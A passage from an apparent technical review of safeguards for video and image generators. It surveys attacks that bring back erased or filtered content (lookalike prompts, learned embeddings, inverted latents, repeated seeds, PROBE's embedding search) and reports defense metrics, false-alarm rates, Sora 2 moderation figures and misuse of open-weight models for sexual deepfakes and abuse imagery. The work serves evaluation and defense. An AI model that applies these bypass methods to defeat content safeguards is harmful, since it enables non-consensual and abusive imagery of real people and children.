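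*AEGIS* also examines prompts that replace something prohibited with a lookalike, such as red paint for blood. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model's internal activity for these prompts at first resembled its activity for harmless ones, then moved toward the harmful pattern at intermediate steps. If video generators behave the same way, the prompt about a man in red syrup could pass a three-step vote on the half-finished video, even if the attacker had not searched for a way past it.

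The available evidence on SAFREE comes from existing attack prompts. *AEGIS* reports that 13% to 77% of nudity prompts succeeded against SAFREE in image generation, depending on the prompt list, compared with 45% to 98% without a defense. The 77% is for Ring-A-Bell prompts, for which *Decoupled Safety Control* reports 27.8% with the same generator.

Such disagreements between studies are common. *ActErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of MMA-Diffusion attack prompts succeeded against a defense called AdaVD, while Gong and colleagues measured 14%. In the *ActErase* test, AdaVD also halved the match between ordinary captions and images, so that setup may not have worked properly. On average, only 0.60% of established attacks succeeded against Sun and colleagues' own defense, but an adaptive attack by another team would test it more convincingly.

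### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

Attackers can use inputs other than words. In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested three methods that remove a concept from Stable Diffusion by changing its weights. They removed ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes and cats, and then tried to bring them back with two kinds of non-word input.

A **learned embedding** is a new "word" that an optimizer creates from example pictures. To use one, the attacker needs a service or a local copy of the model that accepts custom embeddings. The strongest version of the attack also requires the defended model's weights, because the optimizer runs on that model. A weaker version runs the optimizer on the original, undefended model.

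An **inverted latent** is the noise that would produce a given picture, found by running the sampler backward from that picture. To use one, the attacker must be able to set the generator's starting latent. A text-only interface doesn't allow this, but some editing tools invert uploaded pictures in normal use.

The table shows how often the removed concept reappeared. The original model produced it 96.1% of the time from ordinary text.

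| Input | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Text from an automated attack | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding learned on the defended model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent inverted on the original model | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent inverted on the defended model | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

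Receler, whose training included attack prompts, held up well against text attacks and against embeddings learned elsewhere, but inverted latents defeated it. Training against one kind of attack evidently gave it little protection against another. The latent results are for an empty prompt, the hardest case for the defenses.

Inversion is less useful to an attacker than these percentages suggest, because the attacker must already have a picture of the prohibited thing and the output looks much like that picture. Reproducing the picture's content would be more dangerous on a video generator, where someone could supply a picture and ask for new motion.

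Weng and colleagues also built a run-time repair called IRECE. About a fifth of the way through generation, it uses cross-attention to find the part of the latent that corresponds to the removed concept. It replaces that part with fresh noise and lets the model continue:

$$x_t^*=(1-M)\odot x_t+M\odot\xi$$

The mask $M$ is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere, and $\xi$ is random noise. In the hardest case, the repair reduced how often the concept reappeared from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. Many attempts still succeeded, even though the inputs weren't designed to beat the repair. The operator also has to name the concept in advance. On video, the mask would have to follow the object from frame to frame, or the replacement might flicker.

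### Repeated tries and reused seeds

An attacker without special access can still resubmit a prompt. If the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability $p=7.5\%$, the chance of at least one success in eight tries is $1-(1-0.075)^8$, or 46%. To keep that chance below 10% over ten tries, an operator would need to keep $p$ to about 1%. Limiting retries after a refusal can therefore help as much as a better detector, at least until the attacker opens more accounts.

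Real tries aren't fully independent, because some requests are much easier than others. Suppose a quarter of requests succeed 30% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 7.5%, but at least one of eight tries now succeeds for only 24% of all requests, and for 94% of the vulnerable quarter. Estimating from the average can therefore overstate the risk across all requests and badly understate it for the vulnerable ones.

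*The Temporal Moderation Gap* used an automated search that proposed up to 13 prompts for each harmful target, generated clips from them and kept the best prompt. On new random seeds, the chosen prompts succeeded in 7.5% of tries. With four seeds per target, 21.1% of targets had at least one success, compared with the 26.8% expected if tries were independent.

In an earlier run on 60 targets, the same search appeared to succeed 46.7% of the time, but the researchers had scored each chosen prompt on the seed they used to select it. The same prompt and seed produce the same clip, so the score reused the possibly lucky result that had led the search to choose the prompt. It therefore measured how often at least one candidate worked, and couldn't show how well the chosen prompt would work with other seeds.

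Reusing the seed explains only part of the drop from 46.7% to 7.5%. The success rate of the unmodified prompts, which involved no selection, also fell, from 11.7% in the first run to 5.3% in the second, so the first set of targets or its seed was probably easier. The search's advantage over the unmodified prompts shrank from a factor of 4.0 to 1.4, which is a better measure of the inflation.

The researchers warn that other feedback-driven attacks can have the same problem if they select and score on the same clips. Among these attacks, the researchers include a prompt optimizer with reported success rates of 55% to 69%, although they didn't rerun it. Inflated attack rates can also distort tests of defenses. If the undefended result comes from a lucky seed and the defended result from a new one, the defense is credited with a drop that would have happened without it.

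The 46.7% figure is still relevant to someone who needs only one harmful clip. It comes from up to 13 tries, so a fair comparison would also give the unmodified prompt 13 tries.

### When two defenses miss the same videos

Operators often combine defenses in the hope that their protection multiplies. If a prompt filter and an output check each miss 10% of attacks, multiplying the two rates suggests that only 1% will get through. The correct calculation is

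$$P(\text{both miss})=P(A\text{ misses})\times P(B\text{ misses, given that }A\text{ missed})$$

If the output check misses 60% of the attacks that got past the filter, 6% get through.

Results for live streams suggest that the scorer and video model fail more often on prompts that get past the text filter. In the main test by Cao, Ding and colleagues, they let through about 5% of the harmful frames. On prompts rewritten until the text filter accepted them, they let through 17%, apparently because requests vague enough to pass the filter are also harder for the scorer. Multiplying the filter's miss rate by 5% would therefore understate the remaining harm by a factor of more than three.

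Adding a second check that ignores frame order does not help detect a video that is harmful only because of the order of its frames. Such checks cannot distinguish the video from a harmless shuffled copy, so if an operator sets ten of them to pass the copy, all ten will also pass the harmful original.

Checks with different weaknesses work better together. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* used an adaptive search to find clips that fool the order-aware detector by staying harmful even after shuffling. The search reduced the detector's AUC to 0.52, almost the same as guessing. But harm that survives shuffling has to be visible in individual frames, where the frame check can find it. Combining the checks helped, keeping the attacker's success rate near 30%, but that is still far above the few percent one might expect from multiplying their separate miss rates.

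Some defenses with two parts need both to work, so the second does not back up the first. Dynamic Semantic Steering, for example, lets harm through if its trigger fails to fire or if the correction that follows fails. Under the attack on the trigger, 10.0% of the sexual images got past the trigger and another 7.5% survived the correction, for a total of 17.5%.

An attacker can also search for prompts that get past all the checks at once, so testing each check separately can't measure how well they work together. To measure that, the operator has to attack the complete system and count the harmful videos that reach the user.

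## Measuring wrongful blocking, lost quality and delay

Defenses can also hinder people with legitimate requests. Suppose a nursing teacher asks a video service for a clip of a nurse cleaning a deep cut. A detector might refuse the request or stop the video halfway. Steering might return a clip in which the skin is intact, which is useless for the lesson. Even if the teacher gets the right clip, the checks may have delayed it. A defense can do well on one of these problems and badly on another, so a test has to measure all three.

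### How researchers measure each cost

The false positive rate covers harmless videos that are refused or stopped. It depends heavily on which harmless requests the researchers choose, because almost any detector can recognize a birthday party as safe, while wound care is much harder. A low rate also takes many tests to establish. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless videos still has a 5% chance of passing 300 of them without a mistake. A perfect score on a smaller set, such as the 64 harmless clips in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, therefore can't rule out a rate of 1%.

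To measure how much a defense alters a video, the structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of matching frames in the defended and undefended versions from the same random seed:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's average brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance of the two patches. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

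Suppose four neighboring pixels have the brightness values 0, 1, 0, 1 in one video and 1, 0, 1, 0 in the other. Both videos show equally sharp stripes, shifted by one pixel. The averages are 0.5, the variances 0.25 and the covariance −0.25. Without the constants, the result is

$$\frac{0.5\times(-0.5)}{0.5\times 0.5}=-1$$

which is the lowest possible score. Low similarity therefore need not mean low quality. If the defense moves the nurse from the right side of the frame to the left, SSIM drops sharply, but the clip may be just as good for the lesson. High similarity can also mislead. If the cut fills only 2% of the picture, erasing it barely changes SSIM but ruins the clip.

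These scores would be easier to interpret alongside the SSIM between two videos that the undefended model generates from the same prompt with different seeds. If that SSIM is about 0.3, a defense that scores 0.34 changes the video about as much as changing the seed does.

LPIPS, another common measure, uses a neural network to extract features from the frames and compares those instead of pixels, so it tolerates small shifts better. A score of 0 means the pictures are identical. Researchers can also apply it to neighboring frames of a single video to measure flicker. But a frozen video would get a perfect score, so a defense that reduces movement can appear to improve the video.

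Agreement with the prompt, usually measured by a CLIP score, is closer to what users care about. The comparison must use the user's original words, because a defense that rewrites prompts could otherwise score well by matching its own text. The measure is also coarse, so a video of a nurse holding an uninjured arm may match the teacher's request almost as well as the right video does.

A preference win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer the defended video, can reveal defects that the other measures miss. With 100 pairs of equally good videos, chance alone can produce a win rate anywhere from about 40% to 60%. To show how much quality legitimate users lose, the pairs have to come from harmless prompts, unlike those in the REINS tests.

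Delay is the number of seconds the defense adds to a legitimate request. An average can hide long waits, such as the five seconds that SafeLens needs for difficult clips. OpenAI told developers who used Sora that a single video can take several minutes, so five more seconds would hardly matter there. The same delay would make a live stream unusable.

### Five defenses on the same prompts

The SafeCA study is one of the few to compare several video defenses on both safety and side effects. Liang and colleagues ran five defenses on 280 jailbreak prompts from *T2VSafetyBench* and on 100 clean prompts in the style of WebVid, a collection of captioned stock videos. The last four columns of the table give the results for the clean prompts and the running times. Semantic distance measures how much the content changed, and temporal LPIPS measures flicker.

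| Defense | Attack success (%) | Semantic distance | SSIM | Temporal LPIPS | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.29 | 0 | 1 | 0.0605 | – |
| SAFREE | 39.64 | 0.0379 | 0.1877 | 0.1949 | 545.1 |
| VideoEraser | 43.25 | 0.0377 | 0.1110 | 0.2342 | 672.7 |
| Keyword filter | 45.36 | 0 | 1 | 0.0632 | 0.02 |
| T2VShield | 29.73 | 0.0222 | 0.3766 | 0.0612 | 17.1 |
| SafeCA | 23.93 | 0.0316 | 0.3449 | 0.0585 | 0.1 |

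SafeCA stopped the most attacks, and its lead over T2VShield is probably real. The lead was about 16 videos out of 280, which on its own could be due to chance, but SafeCA also led by six to seven points in separate results for Open-Sora and CogVideo. On clean prompts, T2VShield changed the videos slightly less than SafeCA did.

Neither defense added noticeable flicker, so their low SSIM scores don't necessarily mean the videos were worse. SAFREE and VideoEraser, by contrast, raised the flicker score to more than three times the undefended level, so their videos were probably visibly damaged.

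That result is surprising for VideoEraser, because its developers found no loss of visual quality on AnimateDiff. Liang and colleagues ran the rival defenses themselves, and they may not have tuned SAFREE and VideoEraser as carefully as the developers would have. This is less of a concern for T2VShield, since Siyuan Liang led the work on both T2VShield and SafeCA. The ranking also depends on the generator. On CogVideo, 31.14% of attacks succeeded against VideoEraser and 34.29% against T2VShield, while on Open-Sora the rates were 41.56% for VideoEraser and 29.53% for T2VShield.

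The running times are probably not comparable. Liang and colleagues describe T2VShield's 17.1 seconds as the highest overhead, although their table lists far longer times for SAFREE and VideoEraser. Both would make sense if those two figures include the whole generation and the others only the time added. VideoEraser's developers found that it made generation 1.4 times as long. If 672.7 seconds is the total, the undefended model would take

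$$\frac{672.7}{1.4}\approx 481\text{ seconds}$$

and VideoEraser would add about 192 seconds. SAFREE would add about 65. They would still be the slowest of the five, but by much less than the table suggests.

The keyword filter stopped almost as many attacks as VideoEraser in a tiny fraction of the time. On the optimized prompts from T2V-OptJail, it lowered the success rate from 59.29% to 48.57%. But its similarity scores are perfect partly because a filter doesn't alter the videos it allows, and a refused prompt leaves no video to compare. If it had allowed all 100 clean prompts, its flicker score should have matched the undefended model's. The score was slightly higher, possibly because the filter refused some clean prompts and the average covers only the others. The comparison doesn't include a refusal rate, so it doesn't measure the main drawback of a keyword filter, which is that it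 blocks clean prompts.

The results also depend on what counts as an attack. The study's example of a jailbreak is the beach prompt from which SafeCA deleted a bikini. The prompt asks for a "girl," which could mean a child, but the same scene with an adult would be ordinary holiday footage. If a test set contains many such borderline prompts, a defense can lower its attack success rate by spoiling legitimate videos.

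### False alarms when harm is rare

If a share $\pi$ of requests is unsafe, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}$$

where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate. On MagicTime, the three-step version of Latent Variable Defense caught 91% of unsafe videos and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones, while the twenty-step version caught 99% and wrongly flagged 2%. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 requests are unsafe. The three-step version would raise 910 correct alarms and 9,900 wrong ones, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct. The twenty-step version would raise 990 correct alarms and 1,980 wrong ones, so a third would be correct.

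| Share of requests that are unsafe | Correct alarms, three steps (%) | Correct alarms, twenty steps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.1 | 98.0 |
| 10% | 50.3 | 84.6 |
| 1% | 8.4 | 33.3 |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 4.7 |

The detectors look almost equally good in the top row, which corresponds to a typical research test set. When harm is rare, nearly all of the difference between them comes from false positives. At a 1% rate of harm, raising the three-step version's detection rate to 99% would increase the share of its alarms that are correct only from 8.4% to 9.1%. Cutting its false positive rate to 2% would increase that share to 31.5%.

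An operator therefore shouldn't suspend an account after one alarm, and people who review flagged videos will mostly see harmless ones. A second, more accurate check on flagged videos can help a lot, as it did in the live-stream tests, where the video model confirmed the scorer's alarms.

A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false. If releasing a harmful video is 50 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, stopping a video is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. At that ratio, an operator should act on alarms that are right only 8% of the time. The right ratio depends on the category, because most users can retry a wrongly stopped landscape video, but nobody can fully undo the release of a sexual video of a real person.

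False alarms also add up for regular users. If errors are independent, someone who makes 20 harmless clips has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful stop at a false positive rate of 2%, and an 88% chance at 10%. In practice, errors will probably cluster, so a travel blogger might never have a problem while the nursing teacher gets refused repeatedly.

Rare harm also changes how much computation early stopping saves. The tenfold saving that Pang and colleagues report for MagicTime amounts to 76.5 seconds per stopped video. But if only 1% of requests are unsafe and the detector catches 95% of them, the average saving per request is

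$$0.01\times0.95\times76.5\approx0.7\text{ seconds}$$

If the checks take longer than that on each request, the defense uses more computation than it saves. Five of Kwon and colleagues' fast preview checks would take 0.2 seconds, while five checks with CogVideoX's full decoder would take about 20 seconds. Wrongful stops also save computation, but many of the users who are wrongly blocked will try again.

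Public test results rarely include the share of real requests that are unsafe. In its safety documentation for the GPT-Image-2.5 models, OpenAI warns that its test prompts were designed to produce violations, so the results don't reflect how often such prompts occur in normal use.

### The rates OpenAI reported for Sora 2

For Sora 2, OpenAI published a detection rate and a wrongful blocking rate for each of six categories. Before generation, text and image classifiers could block a prompt or an uploaded picture. After generation, OpenAI used the reasoning model, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and other output checks. It applied stricter thresholds to users who might be under 18 and to videos in Sora's public feed.

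To test the system, OpenAI collected thousands of adversarial prompts from its red team. It ran them through a "helpful-only" version of the generator, presumably one without the usual safety training, to produce enough harmful videos to test the checks. It graded the videos and measured how many harmful ones the checks stopped and how many harmless ones they allowed. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above, assuming that 1% of videos are unsafe in the given category.

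| Category | Unsafe videos stopped (%) | Harmless videos wrongly stopped (%) | Correct alarms at 1% unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.0 | 3.8 | 20 |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 98.4 | 2.4 | 29 |
| Self-harm | 99.7 | 5.4 | 16 |
| Violence and gore | 95.1 | 3.0 | 24 |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.5 | 1.3 | 42 |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8 | 0.9 | 52 |

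The self-harm check missed the fewest harmful videos and wrongly stopped the most harmless ones, which is what a stricter threshold would produce. The extremism check made fewer errors of both kinds than the violence check, so a different threshold can't explain that gap. Extremist symbols and slogans may be easier to recognize than the line between prohibited gore and acceptable violence.

The harmless videos in this test probably came from adversarial prompts that happened to produce acceptable results. Such videos are likely harder to judge than ordinary ones, so in daily use the wrongful-stop rate may have been lower and the share of correct alarms higher. OpenAI didn't publish the number of videos in each category, so the margins of error are unknown.

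The test also understates how often users were wrongly blocked, because its rates cover only the output checks. If the prompt filter had wrongly refused 3% of requests and the output checks had wrongly blocked 3% of the rest, the total would have been 5.9%.

The test also counts a block as wrong only if the video complied with OpenAI's own policy, which could be restrictive. The developer version of Sora rejected all real people, copyrighted characters, copyrighted music and input images with human faces. It allowed only content suitable for viewers under 18. If the nursing teacher had uploaded a photo of a student practicing on a colleague, the service would have refused it, and the refusal wouldn't have counted as an error. Two services can therefore have the same false positive rate even if one prohibits far more legitimate video than the other.

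These rates are for a service that OpenAI has since discontinued. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the website and app closed on April 26, 2026, five months before the developer version. *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information, says OpenAI is negotiating to hand Sora to a startup founded by film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, Sora's former research head Bill Peebles and a third partner. The startup plans to turn Sora into a professional film tool, but the two companies haven't agreed on terms. Filmmakers probably request staged violence far more often than the average Sora user did, so a new operator would have to measure wrongful stops again.

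### Testing harmless requests that look risky

*OVERT* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, is a harder test of over-blocking than ordinary captions. It has 4,600 automatically generated prompts, in nine safety categories, that are harmless but likely to trigger a refusal. It also has 1,785 unsafe prompts, without which a model could get a perfect score by accepting everything.

Refusal rates on such a benchmark are likely to be much higher than in daily use, because its designers looked for difficult cases. The rates are more useful for comparing services and finding weak spots than for estimating how many customers a service turns away.

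A video version would need scenes in which the action determines whether the content is acceptable. It could include a life drawing class, a surgeon making an incision, a news reconstruction of a bombing and a history lesson about a massacre. Each prompt should have a harmful counterpart that looks similar, such as an incision made during a kidnapping instead of in an operating room. The live-stream tests came closest to this with their boxing, slaughterhouse and life drawing prompts.

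Counting refusals would not be enough to measure the harm to legitimate users from defenses that steer the generator or rewrite the prompt. Suppose one defense refuses 10 of 100 legitimate requests and leaves the other 90 videos unchanged, while a second refuses none but removes the main subject from 25 videos. The second defense fulfills only 75 requests, compared with 90 for the first. Raters would need to check each delivered video for the specific thing the user asked for, such as an incision or a bombed building.

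Google has published less about these side effects than OpenAI has. The May 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes human and automated red teaming and "advanced production filters" for the company's video model. It lists failures during harmless use as one of two main safety concerns but gives no rate for missed harm or wrongful refusals.

Google Cloud tells developers using Veo, an older video model, that filters check text, images and videos for categories such as violence and sexual content, and that a refused request may return an error message. In March 2026, a user complained on Google's developer forum that Veo 3.1 had blocked a "wholesome commercial storyboard" as a child-safety risk. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but an operator could collect such cases, check them and add the confirmed errors to a test set.

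Operators also need to repeat these tests when their products change. In November 2026, Google released a version of its video model that can generate 15-second clips (Nangia, 2026, *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*). At 24 frames per second, a 15-second clip has 360 frames and a five-second clip has 120. Suppose a classifier has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless frame, independently of the others. Under the Cosmos rule, which blocks a clip if any frame is flagged, it would block 11% of harmless five-second clips and 30% of harmless 15-second ones. Google hasn't disclosed whether it uses such a rule.

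## What happens to safeguards when model weights are released

A defense that runs alongside a video model, however accurate, works only if whoever runs the model also runs the defense. Output classifiers, early-stopping checks and steering rules are separate from the model's weights, so someone who downloads only the weights gets an undefended model.

Whoever controls the computer running the model therefore decides which safeguards run. When a company hosts an open-weight model, its customers send prompts and receive videos without handling the weights, so the company can put every request through a filter, a steering rule and an output check. Someone who runs the model privately can leave these out.

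### What developers ship

Most open-weight video models lack built-in safety mechanisms, according to Kundu and colleagues. NVIDIA's Cosmos is an exception, which comes with a frame filter and face pixelation. It was released in January 2025 under the NVIDIA Open Model License, which at the time ended a user's right to use the model if they disabled or weakened a safety guardrail. A robotics company would take that term seriously, but NVIDIA is unlikely to find out about a violation by someone running the model at home.

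Alibaba released Wan2.1 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license with no list of prohibited uses. Tencent's license for HunyuanVideo and Lightricks' license for LTX-Video both prohibit certain uses, and Tencent's doesn't cover the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Such terms give a developer grounds to sue and a hosting site grounds to remove a derived model, but they don't provide any screening of the videos people generate.

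### What people make with open models

The most direct evidence about video comes from *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which collected 41 days of posts from a 4chan board where people request sexual images of real people and others make them. It identified 15,902 AI-generated images and 8,203 videos. The video count includes every video the researchers could process, because over 98% of a random sample of 200 were AI-generated sexual content. About 60% of the videos showed people who weren't celebrities.

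Cui and colleagues identified each video's generator by running a commercial detector on five random frames and taking the majority verdict. The detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to Hunyuan. This is good evidence that open-weight models supply most of the videos on this board, although it depends on how well the detector tells generators apart. It doesn't measure their share of all misuse, because people may go to such a board for content that hosted services refuse to make. Nor does it prove that people ran Wan privately, since a website that sells such videos could be running it too.

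#### Downloadable add-ons

People often adapt an open model with a LoRA, a small file of extra weights that lets it generate a particular person, style or act. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted over 34,000 models labeled as depicting celebrities on Civitai, a site for sharing AI models. About 80% were LoRAs, and users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times. Each of these add-ons depends on an open base model, so they are clearly attributable to the release of model weights. But the study covered image generators, and download counts don't show what people made or whether it was sexual.

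Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 paid requests on Civitai from October 2023 to January 2025, mostly for LoRAs. Based on Civitai's ratings of the example pictures, 43% of the requests were classed as adult content. The researchers confirmed that 323 requests (6.7%) sought a real person's likeness, and only 24 of those came with pictures rated as adult content. The other 299 could still lead to harm, because the buyer of a realistic likeness can later use it in a sexual scene. The figures measure demand, not how many harmful pictures or videos resulted.

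Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, after the period covered by Ghosh and colleagues' data. But removing a model from one site has a limited effect. Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 add-ons that their publishers described as adult content, 864 of which depicted a specific person. Almost all the adult add-ons were available from a single archive. Of the models shared there, 63.0% had been deleted at least once from the site that first published them, usually Hugging Face or Civitai, but people could still download them.

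Removing add-ons (LoRAs) for particular people is also less effective for video than for images. An image-to-video model can take someone's appearance from one photo, so the user doesn't need a LoRA of that person. Cui and colleagues suggest this is one reason private individuals appear more often in the videos than in the images.

#### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse material and works to remove it, first encountered AI-generated abuse videos in early 2024. Some of the first examples replaced the face in existing adult pornography with a child's, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The IWF found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, according to its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), and later revised the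 2025 total to 3,443.

The newest figures cover only still images. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF identified 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. That is about 2.8 times the average half-year rate of 2025.

These totals can't be divided between open and hosted models, because they count files by content, not by the model that generated them. People without technical skill can now produce such imagery with a single application, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), and an application may run an open model that its users never see. The totals also depend partly on where and how much analysts searched. A rise from 13 to over 3,400 is too large to dismiss as a product of differences in searching, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from the release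 of model weights.

### Protections in the weights

Some protections are part of the downloaded file. A developer can remove harmful material from the training data, so that the model never learns it well, or use concept erasure, which changes the trained weights to suppress a concept. A user can't avoid these protections by leaving out a separate program, but may be able to undo them by training the model further.

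Alibaba's developers reported filtering inappropriate content out of Wan's training data, but Cui and colleagues note that others still fine-tuned the model to produce sexual content. The filtering also seems to have left a good deal of such content in the data. When Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, gave nudity prompts to the unmodified Wan2.2-5B, the NudeNet detector found nudity 67.3% of the time. This figure may be too high because NudeNet also has categories for bare armpits, bellies and feet. Even so, the result suggests that filtering alone is not enough protection.

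#### Editing a direction out of the weights

The low-rank refusal vector of Facchiano and colleagues can become a permanent change to the model. Suppose $r$ is the direction that represents the unwanted concept and $W$ is the weight matrix of the next layer. In its simplest form, the edit replaces $W$ with

$$\tilde W=W\left(I-\lambda\,\frac{r\,r^{\top}}{\lVert r\rVert^2}\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ sets the strength. If $r$ is (1, 0), $\lambda$ is 1 and the layer receives (3, 4), the edited layer behaves as if it had received (0, 4). The edit takes 0.4 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 1,000 for fine-tuning the same generator, and it adds nothing to the time needed to make a video.

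On Open-Sora, the edit reduced the average share of unsafe videos over five categories from 48.9% to 12.6%. On ZeroScope, the share fell from 68.1% to 9.9%, compared with 43.1% for SAFREE. Copyrighted and trademarked content was the hardest category, with 33.0% still unsafe. Facchiano and colleagues also compared their method with NullSCE, which uses fine-tuning. Over the four categories tested with both methods on Open-Sora, an average of 25.5% of videos remained unsafe with NullSCE and 14.4% with the refusal vector. This comparison excludes gore, the category where the refusal vector improved most.

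Applying all five edits together to Open-Sora reduced the share of unsafe videos in a smaller test from 63% to 16% for pornography and from 87% to 15% for gore. But on prompts about dangerous actions, a measure of how far the videos differ from real ones rose from 221 to 579, which suggests that those videos became much less realistic. These quality scores come from the harmful categories, so they don't measure damage to legitimate videos.

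Facchiano and colleagues describe the change as irreversible, which is true in the sense that at $\lambda=1$ nobody can calculate the old matrix from the new one. An attacker could still teach the model the concept again through further training, without recovering the exact old values, and they don't report a test of this. If the developer has already published the original model, people can also keep using it, so editing the weights offers the most protection before the first release.

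#### How much PROBE brought back

Xie and colleagues tested how much of an erased concept a video model can still produce. They kept the model's weights fixed and looked for an input that would bring the concept back, much as Weng and colleagues did with learned embeddings for image models. The original, unerased model first generated reference videos that showed the concept. An optimizer then adjusted the embeddings of a few artificial words, $v$, to minimize

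$$L(v)=L_{\text{rec}}(v)+\lambda\,L_{\text{align}}(v)$$

The first term measures how poorly the erased model predicts the noise in the reference videos, given $v$ as its prompt. The second is the squared distance between the model's predicted clean latent and the latent of the reference video. Without the second term, an optimizer meant to recover a dog might instead recover grass and a leash, because those often appear in the same videos.

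The table gives nudity rates for three defenses. T2VUnlearning fine-tunes the weights, while SAFREE and the negative prompt act only at run time. Each cell gives the rate with the defense, then the rate after the search.

| Generator | No defense (%) | T2VUnlearning (%) | SAFREE (%) | Negative prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 19.6 / 28.9 | 35.2 / 56.2 | 42.8 / 56.2 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 11.1 / 12.4 | 38.5 / 58.3 | 47.1 / 61.8 |
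| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 18.6 / 31.3 | 45.8 / 51.7 | 56.1 / 65.3 |

The two run-time defenses lost most or all of their effect, except SAFREE on Wan. Those results matter mainly to a host that accepts custom embeddings, since a private user could run the model without either defense. T2VUnlearning is the relevant defense for released weights. Before any search, the erased models still produced nudity 11% to 20% of the time. The search restored about a quarter of what erasure had removed on CogVideoX-2B and Wan, but only 3% on CogVideoX-5B. In an extra test on HunyuanVideo, erasure cut the nudity rate from 78.6% to 16.7%, and the search raised it to 27.8% at most.

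These numbers are less precise than they look. On CogVideoX-2B, the rate after the search was 25.6% with 10 reference videos, 28.9% with 100 and 23.5% with 200. The main result uses 100, the setting with the highest rate. Human raters also agreed only partly with the detectors. After the search, an image classifier recognized more of the everyday objects that T2VUnlearning had erased (10.3%, up from 7.4%), but the average human score for whether the object was present fell from 0.70 to 0.52.

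Xie and colleagues argue that anything the search recovers must already have been in the model, because the weights don't change. That is a little too strong, since the optimized words also carry information from the reference videos. Running the search on a model that had never learned the concept would be a useful control. But one of their tests does support them. When the optimizer started from random values instead of the concept's own word, nudity stayed at 19.4%, about where it was before the search, so the reference videos alone evidently weren't enough to recover the concept.

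The paper also describes the risk that concepts absent from the early frames return later. This pattern was weak for nudity. On CogVideoX-2B with a negative prompt, the detector's score averaged 0.26 and typically varied by about 0.01 from frame to frame.

The search recovered little of real people's faces. On CogVideoX-5B, it made the generated faces slightly more similar to Barack Obama's and failed for Donald Trump's. But erasing a famous name from the text side of a model might not stop someone from animating a photo of that person, and it doesn't protect people whose names the model never learned.

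PROBE changes only the input. Someone with the weights can also change the model, so the recovered amounts are probably a lower limit on what a determined user could get.

#### The November 2026 audit

Erasure can also fail without any attack. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often erased content appears in ordinary use. The audit used 1,500 images from each version of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator. With explicit prompts, the NudeNet detector found nudity in 88.2% of the original model's images. The share was 16.4% after UCE, which edits cross-attention weights directly, 9.8% after ESD, which fine-tunes the model, and 1.4% after RECE, a stronger direct edit.

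Safe Latent Diffusion, which acts only at run time, left the rate at 85.5%. The method's settings and the very explicit prompts probably explain this result, because the same method worked far better on sexual prompts in Xiang and colleagues' test.

Zhu's main contribution is a way to estimate how deeply an edit has removed a concept without searching for attack prompts. The audit finds the smallest push, added over the denoising steps, that makes the erased model produce the concept. In theory, this effort equals

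$$B=-\log P$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model produces the concept without the push. A concept that appears in 10% of images would have a barrier of 2.3, and one that appears in 0.1% would have a barrier of 6.9.

The estimates are useful for ranking defenses but not as probabilities. The estimated barrier for ESD was 75.5, which would correspond to a chance of about $10^{-33}$ that an image contains nudity, yet almost a tenth of its images did. Zhu therefore uses the estimates only to rank defenses. In all 18 comparisons between two defenses against the same concept, the concept appeared less often with the defense that had the higher barrier.

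The measured amount of remaining nudity also depends on the detector. A third nudity detector flagged 29% to 99% of images, compared with 0.8% to 18% for NudeNet, though it ranked the methods the same way.

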